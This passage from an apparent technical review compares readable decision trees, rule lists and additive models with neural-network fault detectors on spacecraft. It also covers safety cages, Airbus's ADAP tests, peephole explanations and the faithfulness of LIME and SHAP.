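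They are right that an inexact explanation can be useful, and Rudin's "must be wrong" does not by itself show otherwise. But physicists know when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, while an operator who receives a LIME or SHAP ranking for one alarm usually cannot tell whether it is reliable. Narayan and Martin's simulations showed how often these rankings can miss the relevant measurements. The rankings may be good enough for learning how a detector generally behaves, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether to switch a particular unit back on.

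Another reply is that testing matters more than understanding. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, discusses the philosopher Alex John London's version of this argument. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they do not understand because clinical trials show that they work, and London would judge medical AI by the same standard. Grote objects that trial results transfer less easily for a model than for a drug, because a model's performance can change between two hospitals in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease had surpassed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

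The same problem arises between a simulator and a spacecraft, and a mission will rarely have enough real faults for anything like a clinical trial. That makes reasons to trust a detector other than test results more valuable, which favors the readable tree. But the tree's thresholds come from the same simulator as the network's weights, so the tree needs testing too.

### Where readability runs out

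Lipton doubts that any type of model is inherently readable, because a deep tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also points out that a tree's size can mean its total number of nodes or the length of the path that one input takes. Engineers reviewing a detector before launch have to read the whole tree, but an operator diagnosing an alarm needs only one path. An operator may therefore be able to trace an alarm through a fifteen-layer tree that is too large to review in full.

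Even a short path can mislead by including conditions that don't affect the result. Suppose that the example tree raises an alarm after finding that the gyroscope is flat, the accelerometer is steady and the reading is 8. A reading of 8 raises an alarm whatever the other two tests find, so those two conditions are redundant, but an operator might think that all three matter. Moving the limit check to the top would fix this path but create a redundant condition in another. The tree would reach the frozen-signal alarm only after finding the reading in range, although that alarm does not depend on the range.

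*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports that, for many public datasets, most paths in the learned trees contained redundant conditions. In one example in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), up to 60% of the features on a path were redundant. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza (2022) proves that any decision tree for certain functions must have such paths, and concludes that trees should not be called interpretable if that means giving succinct explanations.

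That conclusion is too strong for a small fault detector. The redundant conditions make the path longer than necessary, but they are true and the tree did test them, so the path is still a faithful record. Software on the ground can also shorten it by dropping each condition in turn and checking whether the rest still guarantee the alarm, which is fast for a single tree.

An explanation can be much harder to check for an ensemble of trees than for a single tree. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how much computation various kinds of explanation require. For one tree, checking whether a set of measurements guarantees the output takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the tree's size. For an ensemble, the same problem is coNP-complete, so no method can be efficient in every case unless a widely held assumption in complexity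 theory is false. The problem remains hard even when each tree is tiny, but it becomes tractable if the number of trees is small.

The more trees a boosted ensemble has, the harder its rules are to read. Any boosted ensemble is equivalent to one deeper tree, which an engineer could build by attaching a copy of the second tree to every end point of the first, and so on. The combined tree's maximum depth is the sum of the individual trees' depths. Three trees of two layers become one tree of at most six layers, which is still readable, but 300 trees of four layers could become one tree of 1,200 layers.

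*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) defends ensembles because Tree-SHAP can efficiently calculate exact SHAP values for them. Tree-SHAP does this for the ensemble's score, which is the sum of the individual trees' outputs. Bassan and colleagues show that the calculation is hard for the final yes-or-no output. In both cases, the operator gets a list of how much each measurement contributed. A large ensemble still has no single branch to trace to a requirement and no single threshold to correct, because the same measurement may appear in hundreds of tests with different thresholds. The dependability argument for one small tree therefore does not apply to a typical XGBoost model.

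Lipton also notes that rules are readable only if their features are understandable. An engineer can follow a test on the difference between two averages, but if developers feed a decision tree the outputs of a neural network, its branches will be short yet nearly meaningless.

### Readable designs with more power

Ordinary tree training is greedy, which means that it never goes back to see whether a different first test would have given a better tree overall. Rudin says that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would do. Newer algorithms search for the best complete model by minimizing

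(share of training samples misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where the size may be the number of end points or rules. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds an end point only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. GOSDT, an algorithm for such trees, found one with seven end points for a credit dataset in 8.1 seconds, according to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*.

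For fault data, developers would have to balance the training set or give missed faults more weight. If one sample in 10,000 is faulty, a model that never raises an alarm has an error of only 0.0001. No extra end point could reduce that error by 0.01, so without this change the "optimal" tree would have no tests.

A related algorithm, TreeFARMS, finds every small tree that scores close to the best. For one criminal-justice dataset, Rudin and colleagues show 1,365 of them in an interactive display. Engineers could look through such a set for the tree that best matches their failure analysis. Rudin regards the abundance of good trees as an advantage because it gives experts more choice, but it also means that a slight change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. On a flight project, retraining could therefore undo the work of tracing branches to requirements, which is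 a reason to edit the tree by hand instead where possible.

A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin describes, finds the best list under the same kind of formula. Falling rule lists put the highest-risk cases first, so the most urgent alarms need the fewest conditions. Readers can misread a rule if they ignore its position, because it applies only when the conditions of all earlier rules are not met.

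Rule sets avoid this. They raise an alarm when every condition in at least one group holds, as in "(gyroscope flat AND turn commanded) OR (reading out of range)". Even with hundreds of groups, the one that holds fully explains the alarm. This format also suits the PUS chain, because each group could be a functional monitor that combines its conditions with AND, and all the monitors could trigger the same recovery action. The project would still have to program new parameters, such as the spread of a signal.

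Other designs replace thresholds with curves. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes trees in which each node applies a step-shaped function to one feature, so one node could separate values that are too low or too high from those in between. An operator reads at most one such function per layer, and the developers cap the depth at six.

A generalized additive model drops the branches altogether and adds up one curve per feature:

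F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

Here β₀ is a starting score and f₁(x₁) is the contribution of the first feature, which an engineer can read off a plot. An explainable boosting machine is a modern version of this model that learns each feature's curve by boosting. Each of its small trees uses only one feature, so all the trees for that feature add up to a single curve. The model therefore stays readable with thousands of trees, unlike an ordinary boosted ensemble.

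Purely additive models cannot compare two measurements. Suppose two gyroscopes measure the same rotation, so that the readings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are healthy while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) indicate a fault. Apart from β₀, which is the same in every case, the two healthy scores add up to f₁(1) + f₂(1) + f₁(−1) + f₂(−1). The two faulty scores add up to the same total, so no choice of curves can score both faulty cases higher than both healthy ones. Developers can solve this by supplying the difference between the readings as a feature, or by adding a function of both readings, f₁₂(x₁, x₂). Explainable boosting machines can include such functions, and *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes how engineers can view them as heatmaps.

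An additive model is easier to edit than a neural network, because a tool called GAM Changer lets an expert reshape its curves directly. But it has no branches to test one by one, and with 40 features every alarm has 40 contributions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) considers these models highly interpretable only when their curves are few and smooth. It also warns that problems with several classes remain difficult. A detector that had to name the fault would need a set of curves for each fault. A rising curve for a gyroscope fault might not mean that this fault was becoming more likely, because the curve for an accelerometer fault could be rising faster.

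Some neural networks are partly readable by design. Rudin's group developed one for images that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training examples and adds up the similarities. A telemetry version might match a window of data against recorded faults, giving operators a past case for comparison. The network would still have learned its own measure of similarity, so operators could see which fault it had matched but not why it rated the two as similar.

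Rudin and colleagues demonstrate their trees and additive models mainly on tables of loan and criminal-justice data, where each column already has a meaning. Telemetry arrives as raw samples, so engineers have to reduce each window of samples to a few meaningful features before they can use any of these designs except the partly readable networks. If they leave out the feature that reveals a fault, even the best possible tree will miss it.

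## The case for a neural network backed by conventional fault protection

A neural network depends less on hand-chosen features, but nobody can read its rules. Some engineers accept this and base their trust on the conventional software around the network. They argue that if that software limits what a wrong output can do, nobody needs to understand how the network reached it.

The Simplex architecture applies this idea to control systems. A high-performance learned controller runs alongside a simpler, verified controller, and a monitor switches to the simpler one when safety conditions no longer hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority, because fully verifying such a controller is often infeasible. A fault detector's authority is its power to trigger recovery actions, such as switching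 off a gyroscope.

### The network's output as one more monitored parameter

In their 2025 follow-up, Gallon and colleagues connected the Astrone KI network to a simulated PUS chain. They considered two places to connect it. If the chain treated the network's output as an event, a single positive prediction would trigger a recovery action. They chose to treat the output as a monitored parameter instead, so that a prediction has to persist first:

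1. At each new sample, ten times a second, the CNN examines the latest 180 samples and outputs 0 (no fault) or 1 (fault) for each sensor.
2. A parameter monitor compares each output with its expected value of 0.
3. A functional monitor fails after 27 consecutive outputs of 1, or 2.7 seconds.
4. The chain runs the recovery action for that sensor.

Everything after the first step is conventional software that an engineer can read. Operators can also disable the network's monitor by command, like any other monitor, without changing its software. Threshold monitoring continues separately as the fallback.

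The researchers tuned the persistency together with the network's settings and the scaling of its inputs. They maximized an F-beta score with β = 0.5, which favors precision, and gave the two sensors equal weight. A long persistency can produce an excellent score by filtering out short faults, so the researchers checked missed faults and delays separately before setting it to 27, just below the shortest simulated fault of 30 samples.

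The shortest fault the system can act on is

shortest detectable fault = minimum detection delay + persistency

Most detection delays were under five samples. With a delay of four, a fault has to last 31 samples for the count to reach 27. This requirement has little effect when a sensor stays frozen, but the system does not respond to brief freezes. The network also detected some faults so late that they ended before recovery could start.

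### Results in simulation

Gallon and colleagues' reaction precision and reaction recall count recovery actions and leave out faults that the network flagged too briefly to trigger one.

| | Accelerometer | Gyroscope |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction precision | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaction recall | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Faults missed entirely | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Faults with an interrupted detection | 10.8% | 7.0% |

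The gyroscope's reaction recall of 0.85 overstates the share of faults that led to a recovery action, because it leaves out faults that the network detected too briefly to trigger one. Of 1,000 gyroscope faults, the network would miss 138. A recall of 0.85 then implies that about 780 triggered recovery and about 80 were detected too briefly. The published figures are rounded, so this split is approximate, but it suggests that closer to 78% than 85% of gyroscope faults led to recovery.

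Gallon and colleagues compare the Astrone KI network with one that Wang and colleagues (2024) developed for drone gyroscopes. The drone network found 99.1% of faults with a false positive rate of 1.1%, while the Astrone KI network found 85% with a false positive rate of 0.57%. Gallon and colleagues attribute their lower recall to tuning for precision. The two teams used different data, so the comparison cannot show how much the tuning reduced recall.

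The network runs easily on space-grade hardware. One prediction took 0.95 milliseconds on a Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ chip and 1.18 milliseconds on a Xilinx Versal, while a new sample arrives only every 100 milliseconds. Compression reduced the model from 414 kilobytes to less than 200 on both chips without substantially lowering its detection scores. *Hera AI FDIR* (Málek, 2025) reports that learned detectors can also run on an older processor, the radiation-tolerant LEON 3.

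Despite these results, Gallon and colleagues call AI-based FDIR "rather experimental" and not dependable enough for operational use. Because the conventional chain eventually detects stuck values, they could try the network on an important function without making the spacecraft depend on it.

Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues have since applied the approach to cameras. In *Onboard-Targeted Segmentation of Straylight in Space Camera Sensors* (2026), they trained a network to mark pixels spoiled by stray sunlight, which the navigation software would ignore while using the rest of the image. The network's errors matter less in this role, because a small false alarm loses some pixels but leaves the camera on. The team left the harder decision of when to reject a whole image, which could trigger a recovery action, for future work.

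### The safety cage

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives European projects a general method for containing a learned model. It defines a safety cage as a set of rules that block every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one. Engineers start with a failure analysis, which lists how the model could fail and what each failure would do to the spacecraft. For each dangerous outcome, they define a safety invariant, a condition that holds while the spacecraft can still avoid that outcome. They then write a rule that prevents or forces a change before the spacecraft violates the invariant.

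In one of the handbook's examples, a network controls the pressure in propulsion pipes, and a rule blocks any command that would exceed the pipes' limit. In another, a network estimates the distance to a target spacecraft from camera images. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines measurements with a model of the motion, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. If the network's estimate falls outside that range, FDIR can return to other sensors or move the spacecraft away.

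The limits are hard to set. They must be loose enough that the cage doesn't reject good outputs, which would make the network pointless, but tight enough to stop dangerous errors. The handbook suggests that the balance can change during a mission. A lunar lander might use a network's altitude estimate at first, then give more weight to a conventional estimate as it nears the surface.

ECSS also advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because two learned models could fail for the same reason. Its software categories run from A, the most critical, to D. Software for a function whose failure could end the mission is normally in category B. With an independent safeguard, a network performing that function can drop to category C, which has less demanding requirements. If the safeguard is also software, it must meet category B, so the stricter requirements apply to the simpler software instead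 of the network.

A cage can check a network that estimates distance more easily than one that detects faults. The Kalman filter calculates distance by another method, so its result can reveal a bad estimate. A fault detector outputs only 0 or 1, and both values are always within limits, so a limit check can't catch a wrong output. To catch a false alarm, the cage would need its own way of telling whether the gyroscope had frozen, and projects consider a network for this task because their conventional monitors do it badly. A physical model of the spacecraft's rotation could provide the check, but a project with a good enough model might not need the network.

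This is an example of the limited performance of safety monitors, which *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a major bottleneck for systems of this kind. The paper's solution lets the monitor use the learned component's outputs under conditions proven to preserve safety. Most such systems prohibit this because the learned component's errors could then affect the monitor. For the frozen gyroscope, a conventional cage can limit the consequences of an alarm, but it usually cannot determine whether the alarm is true.

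### Airbus's ADAP system

Airbus tested a similar design, Anomaly Detection – Anomaly Prognosis (ADAP), which puts neural networks on a separate processor that exchanges PUS messages with the main computer. Airbus Defence and Space's *ADAP Project Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes tests on recorded telemetry from four satellites built on the same platform. Airbus trained the detection networks only on normal telemetry, so it did not have to anticipate each fault. For the tests, it chose three cases that conventional FDIR had handled badly or would have difficulty handling.

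In one case, a design error caused a payload antenna to overheat. The temperatures rose steeply but stayed within their wide limits, and conventional FDIR did not detect the overheating in time. Ground controllers saw the anomaly four hours late, after an electrical discharge had permanently damaged the antenna. ADAP monitored 49 temperature channels, and on most of them it raised an alarm before the point operators had marked as the start of the anomaly. Airbus believes this warning could have prevented the damage.

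A simpler monitor might have prevented it too. The satellite did not check how fast the antenna's temperature was rising, because its designers had not foreseen this failure. A conventional delta check would have needed only one more threshold. The advantage of a network trained on normal data is that designers don't have to think of that check in advance.

Another case involved a sensor that measures pitch and roll by finding the boundary between the warm Earth and cold space. In winter, very cold upper layers of the atmosphere disturbed its readings, and the satellites entered safe mode. ADAP traced the problem to the sensor several time steps before conventional FDIR reacted. For the last case, Airbus artificially reduced the current from a solar panel, and ADAP flagged the drop as soon as it appeared.

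ADAP also included models to predict the recurring sensor disturbance. Airbus compared two neural networks with an XGBoost model, and all three performed similarly, with XGBoost slightly ahead. But the software needed to run XGBoost on the chosen hardware had a considerable license fee, so the case for a neural network here was mostly about cost and tools.

To run the networks on flight-type hardware, Airbus had to quantize them, which means storing their weights with fewer bits. This reduced the performance of the pitch-and-roll models by about 30%, and retraining with quantization in mind only narrowed the loss to about 25%. The solar-panel model lost about 50% but recovered after the same kind of retraining. The Astrone KI network kept its performance on similar chips, so the loss is not inevitable. Still, a project has to test the version it will fly.

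Ales (2023), in *Anomalies Detection And Prognosis Status for Implementation on the Edge*, also describes MOBIA, a study for the French space agency CNES that tried several learned methods on data from simulations and test benches. The faults were frozen gyroscopes and bright light blinding star trackers, the cameras that work out a spacecraft's orientation from the stars. Ales says MOBIA reduced the risk of using neural networks for FDIR but gives no scores, so the study adds little evidence that they are reliable.

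### When the network misses a fault

If the network misses a fault, the conventional chain works as it would have without the network, which is the strongest argument for the design. A detector that finds 78% of frozen gyroscopes early is useful, and the other 22% leave the spacecraft no worse off, provided that the project has not removed or relaxed any conventional monitors because it is relying on the network.

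The fallback can still let a fault interrupt the mission, because it reacts to the damage the fault has caused elsewhere. After operators set one ADAP satellite's onboard clock incorrectly, the satellite turned its solar panels away from the Sun, and their current fell to zero. Conventional FDIR reacted only when the battery voltage had dropped too far, then switched off non-essential equipment and put the satellite in safe mode. ADAP detected the loss of current immediately in the recorded data. If ADAP had missed it, the satellite would still have survived, but with the same interruption to its mission.

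In the antenna case, the conventional chain did not save the equipment. A project therefore has to check, for each fault, whether the conventional chain would catch it. Engineers can do this by injecting the fault into a simulator with the network switched off and seeing whether the conventional chain reacts before anything is permanently damaged. If it doesn't, the network is the only protection against that fault, and its misses matter much more.

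### When the network raises a false alarm

The fallback doesn't help with false alarms. If the network wrongly reports a frozen gyroscope for 2.7 seconds, the PUS chain switches off a healthy unit and starts the backup. Threshold monitoring doesn't reverse this, because the backup's readings are within limits.

Persistency prevents many false recoveries, but fewer than it would if the network's errors were independent. Consecutive windows share 179 of their 180 samples, so an input that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. If errors were independent and the network wrongly flagged 3% of normal samples, the probability of 27 errors in a row from a given sample would be 0.03²⁷, or about 10⁻⁴¹. Gallon and colleagues found that most false alarms were shorter than the persistency, but some lasted as long as the simulated faults, between 30 and 110 samples.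 A persistency long enough to remove those would delay every real recovery by about 11 seconds.

A reaction precision of 0.99 also depends on how often faults occur. For the gyroscope, false recoveries equalled 0.57% of the recoveries that should have occurred. The simulator left about 30 seconds between faults. If it injected a gyroscope fault once a minute, 0.57% would mean one false recovery for every 175 faults, or about one every three hours. Astrone KI would fly in short hops, so it might tolerate this rate. On a satellite that used its gyroscope continuously for years, almost every recovery the network triggered would be unnecessary because real faults would be rare.

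One false alarm can also lead to another. If the network rejects a healthy gyroscope because its output is flat while the spacecraft flies straight, the backup's output will be flat too. The network may then reject the backup, and with no gyroscope left to switch to, FDIR may put the spacecraft in safe mode.

A project can write rules to stop this sequence. It could allow the network to order only one switch until the ground has reviewed the alarm, and never let it switch off the last working unit. It could also use a functional monitor that triggers recovery only when both the network and a conventional check, such as one for a growing error in the spacecraft's orientation, indicate a fault. That would prevent many false recoveries, but the spacecraft would have to wait for the fault to spread, even though the network was added to detect faults early.

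Another option is to let the network act only on some faults. *Space AI* (2025) recommends "assured autonomy", in which the spacecraft handles common, well-understood anomalies itself and refers ambiguous ones to the ground. An alarm about the solar panels could go to operators as a warning, while a frozen gyroscope during a landing might justify immediate action. Operators still have to work out why the network raised a warning, which is easier with the readable tree.

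### When flight data drift from the training data

All of these scores can be expected to hold in flight only if the telemetry resembles the data the network learned from. An ESA (2025) study summary lists this dependence among the main problems for AI-based FDIR, since engineers may not be able to test or simulate every operating condition before launch. Gallon and colleagues evaluated the Astrone KI network on data from the same simulator that produced its training data. They suggest testing it on sensors from other manufacturers but have not yet done so.

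ESA's *Machine Learning-based on board autonomy, failure prognostics and detection* set the ADAP project the goal of a "generic and reusable" approach. But when Airbus Defence and Space applied the pitch-and-roll network to another satellite with the same platform, its performance fell by more than 50%. Airbus mainly suspects differences in signal scale and inconsistent labels, so drift may not be the whole explanation. Even so, an ordinary change such as a difference in scale could also cause a network to make errors in flight.

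Other ADAP networks did better. The solar-panel network detected the clock fault on a satellite it had not trained on. The antenna network raised no false alarms on other satellites, but none of them had suffered a thermal fault, so that test could not measure recall. Ales later reported that the thermal model had detected failures on another satellite, but did not describe them.

The camera study shows how large the effect can be. Gallon and colleagues first trained their network on 7,962 pictures of lens flare from other settings. On simulated space images, that version had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.40, partly because it marked the Sun itself as a flare. Further training on simulated space images raised these to 0.91 and 0.96. The switch to space images was a much bigger change than a sensor would normally undergo in flight, and the team had labeled images to correct for it.

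ECSS distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when an aging camera produces darker images. In behavior drift, the correct response to the same inputs changes, as when an engine fails and the old steering commands no longer work. The cage's protection depends on which errors the drift causes. If the network starts to miss faults, the conventional chain still protects the spacecraft, though late. If healthy telemetry starts to look faulty, the network may raise the same false alarm for hours, too long for any practical persistency check to filter out.

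ECSS suggests a distribution check, which compares incoming data with the training data and reduces trust in the network when they differ. This works for a network that estimates distance, but faults also make telemetry differ from the training data. A check that suppresses the detector's output whenever the input is unfamiliar may therefore do so just when a new fault appears. The problem is worse for an autoencoder, which is itself a kind of distribution check and cannot distinguish harmless aging from a fault.

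Unusual data do not prove that the network's performance has dropped. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026), which deals with onboard models that choose what data to send to Earth, distinguishes a shift in the data from a confirmed loss of performance. Confirmation requires labels or outside evidence. A spacecraft with few faults has few labels for measuring recall, but operators can usually establish afterwards that a unit was healthy, so they can at least count false alarms.

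Regular retraining is one way to keep a detector in step with gradual changes in the telemetry. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) updates its detector with a sliding window that moves forward each month. But retraining can also hide slow faults. If a bearing wears out over a year, a detector retrained each month may learn to treat the wear as normal.

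ECSS recommends retraining on the ground and describes shadow deployment, a cautious way to introduce the new version. The new network runs alongside the old one and engineers record its outputs, but the spacecraft doesn't act on them. A project could treat its first network the same way, by leaving its monitor disabled after launch and counting the recovery actions it would have triggered. If there were none in 1,000 hours of healthy operation, engineers could be 95% confident that the rate of false recoveries was below about one in 330 hours, as long as conditions stayed similar. To show a rate below one a year with the same confidence, they would need about three years without a false recovery.

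## The case for a neural network with explanations added

A safety cage limits the damage from a false alarm, but operators still cannot see why the network raised it. A third group of engineers would keep the network for its accuracy and add a method for showing what the network detected. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space Italia and ESA, take this position in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*. They argue that operators must be able to trace an autonomous decision before they can validate it. Their method, peepholes, adds a few probabilities to each alarm, such as the probability that a signal has jumped or that the fault is in a particular reaction wheel.

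### How peepholes work

Manovi, Capelli and colleagues first tried the idea on image classifiers in *SVD-based Peephole and Clustering to Enhance Trustworthiness in DNN Classifiers* (2024). The method examines one layer in the middle of the network. This layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and adds constants to the results, and in the spacecraft version it has 256 outputs.

1. Engineers apply singular value decomposition to the weights and constants. This finds the directions in the layer's input to which it responds, ranked by strength. They keep the 50 strongest and describe each window of telemetry by its 50 coordinates along them.
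2. They fit 50 overlapping clusters to the coordinates of many windows. A new window then gets a probability of belonging to each cluster.
3. They take windows with known anomalies and count how often each label occurs in each cluster. The probability of a label for a new window is

p(label) = Σ (share of cluster j with that label) × (probability that the window belongs to cluster j)

Suppose a window belongs to cluster 1 with probability 0.8 and to cluster 2 with probability 0.2. If 90% of the labeled windows in cluster 1 and 30% of those in cluster 2 were steps, the probability that this window is a step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

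None of these steps uses a second neural network. Capelli and colleagues avoided one because it would also have been opaque, and perhaps too demanding for an onboard computer. The drawback is that the probabilities always add up to 1 across the known labels, so although an autoencoder can flag a fault that nobody anticipated, the peephole will still represent it as a mixture of the anomalies that engineers labeled in advance.

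### The reaction-wheel test

The telemetry came from an ESA Earth observation mission with four reaction wheels and four signals per wheel. The researchers trained a convolutional autoencoder on normal windows of 16 samples, then corrupted normal windows in five ways: added noise, a constant offset, a single spike, a step, and a change in the signal's frequency content. They set the signal-to-noise ratio to 0 decibels, which normally means a disturbance as strong as the signal itself, so the test gives little evidence about subtle faults.

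The autoencoder detected these anomalies almost perfectly. The researchers scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an anomalous window gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. They tested each type of anomaly on all 16 signals and on only one wheel. The AUC was 1.00 in every case except offsets on one wheel, where it was 0.97.

Peepholes identified the type of anomaly fairly well when all signals were corrupted, but they partly confused frequency changes with noise and steps. When one wheel was corrupted, they also tended to confuse offsets with steps. That may not matter much to an operator, since a step that happened before the window began looks exactly like an offset.

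The peepholes were worse at finding the faulty wheel. They identified it easily for spikes and noise, but for the other three fault types they were strongly biased towards the first wheel, whichever one was faulty. An operator who trusted the label could switch off a healthy wheel. Capelli and colleagues attribute the bias to the autoencoder and present its discovery as a benefit of the method. They may be right, but the test did not rule out the clustering or the labeling as the cause. The telemetry also contained one real anomaly, which the peepholes matched to an offset or step, in agreement with the plotted signals.

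A peephole also does not read the autoencoder's later layers, which affect the reconstruction error that triggers the alarm. Its label describes the telemetry as the network encoded it, but does not explain why the error crossed the threshold.

Capelli and colleagues call the added computation "marginal" without giving a figure, but this seems plausible given the layer's size. The layer already multiplies its inputs by 256 sets of weights. The peephole adds 50 more, about a fifth of that layer's work, plus the comparison with the clusters. The spacecraft needs to do this only after an alarm. Manovi (2026), in *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, measured 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per input for large image networks, but on an NVIDIA H100, which is far more powerful than a spacecraft processor.

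### LIME and SHAP on one alarm

Unlike peepholes, LIME and SHAP use only a network's inputs and outputs. Suppose a network takes as input whether the gyroscope reading is flat and whether the controller has commanded a turn. Both are true, and the network outputs a fault probability of 0.90, which is above its alarm threshold of 0.5. The explanation software replaces one or both inputs with typical values. The table gives the results for this network, A, and another, B.

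| Gyroscope | Turn commanded | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flat | No | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Varying | Yes | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Flat | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |

SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages the change that each one causes. In network A, the flat reading raises the output by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.80 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.50. The turn command adds 0 or 0.60, which averages 0.30. Together with the starting value of 0.10, these contributions add up to exactly 0.90, the network's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that no other way of dividing up the output both adds up exactly and guarantees that a fact's contribution never falls when the model relies on it more.

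LIME's linear fit to the same four outputs depends on how it weights them. If each replaced fact halves a case's weight, the flat reading gets 0.60 and the turn command 0.40. If each replacement cuts the weight to a tenth, they get about 0.75 and 0.55. The explanation of the same network therefore changes with a setting that the user chooses. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites earlier research that found this sensitivity in practice.

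SHAP gives the same contributions for network B as for network A, 0.50 and 0.30. But network A raises an alarm only when both facts are true, while network B also raises one for a flat reading with no turn commanded, so it would reject a healthy gyroscope on a straight flight. An operator could not tell from the SHAP list which network had raised the alarm. SHAP can also calculate interaction values, which measure the combined effect of two features and would reveal the difference, but a detector with 40 features has 780 pairs to check.

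Replacing values causes another problem when signals depend on each other. Lundberg and Lee's practical approximations treat features as independent. The software may therefore combine a strong commanded torque with a rotation rate that this torque could not produce, and the network's output for such a combination may mean very little.

Explanations can still help engineers find mistakes before launch. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed a flaw that the accuracy score did not. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in one class.

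*An Interpretable Anomaly Detection and Identification Framework for Onboard ADCS Fault Management* (2026) gives a similar example for a simulated nanosatellite that turns using electromagnets called magnetorquers. SHAP traced one of an XGBoost model's false alarms mainly to unusually variable magnetorquer signals combined with a steady magnetometer. The researchers concluded that the model had misclassified a busy but healthy period as a fault. Engineers could test this by simulating more such periods, so the explanation would be useful even if only roughly right.

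### Explanations compared with known faults

Besides counting how often the right measurement reached the top three, Narayan and Martin compared all the weights in each explanation with the correct ones. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets are in the same proportions. In a correct explanation, the faulty actuator's output has the most weight, and the command sent to that actuator has half as much. The table shows average scores for the rendezvous maneuver, along with the F1 score of the random forests that detected the faults.

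| Starting conditions | Difficulty | LIME | SHAP | Forest's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Easy | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Fixed | Medium | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Fixed | Hard | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Varied | Easy | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Varied | Medium | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Varied | Hard | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Narayan and Martin conclude that both methods are accurate for severe faults and get worse as faults become subtler. The trend is plausible, but the difficulty levels mix subtlety with other factors. A hard case had a weak fault, a late start and at least ten input features, and a medium case had any two of these. The number of unnecessary features was strongly related to explanation quality, which is useful because a project can choose to give its detector fewer inputs. In a simpler turning maneuver, LIME scored slightly higher on medium cases than on easy ones.

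The scores are also generous because the researchers explained only correct alarms, so faults that the forest missed do not count against the explanations. They also averaged the explanations over all the alarms in a simulated flight, whereas an operator may have to act on the first one. When they accepted only the faulty component itself as correct, the overall average fell from 0.71 to 0.54 for SHAP and from 0.67 to 0.48 for LIME.

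The nanosatellite study leaves neural networks for future work, but its random forest results show that large tree ensembles may need post-hoc explanation too. The standard importance ranking for tree models gave the sun sensors 40% to 47% of the total importance, while SHAP gave them only 10% to 29%. For the random forest, SHAP gave the magnetometers 70%. The researchers trust SHAP here because the standard ranking favors groups of correlated features. An engineer who had seen only that ranking would have misjudged what the model used.

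### When an explanation does not match the model

An explanation can name the right component and still misrepresent the model. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes plausibility, whether an explanation looks reasonable to a person, from faithfulness, whether it reflects how the model reached its output. If an explanation correctly attributes a fault to wheel 2 but the network actually reacted to a temperature, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the network could miss the next wheel fault. Rudin objects to explaining opaque models because the explanations can be unfaithful in this way.

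The nanosatellite researchers also applied Grad-CAM, which uses a CNN's internal gradients to map the inputs that most influenced its output. Grad-CAM attributed 55% to 60% of the importance to the magnetometers, which SHAP also ranked first for the decision tree and random forest. The researchers call this agreement strong evidence of a genuine fault signature. It suggests that the magnetometer signals in the simulation are informative, but it does not show that either method correctly described the model it was explaining.

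A more direct test is to change the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes as it should. Results from other fields vary widely. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports SHAP faithfulness scores of 0.63 for a neural network, 0.79 for a random forest and 0.58 for XGBoost, where 1 is the best possible. LIME scored 0.28, 0.38 and 0.23 respectively. By these scores, the neural network was no harder to explain than XGBoost. Repeated LIME runs on the same input produced lists of top features that overlapped by only 63% to 69%.

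The faithfulness of an explanation depends on the data as much as on the method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a faithfulness violation rate of 6% for both SHAP and LIME on housing data, but 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME on wine data. A spacecraft project would therefore have to measure faithfulness on its own telemetry. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation where a model's output changes in a complicated way even close to the input being explained. They suggest estimating how well the linear formula fits and showing users the result, which a ground team could do for every alarm.

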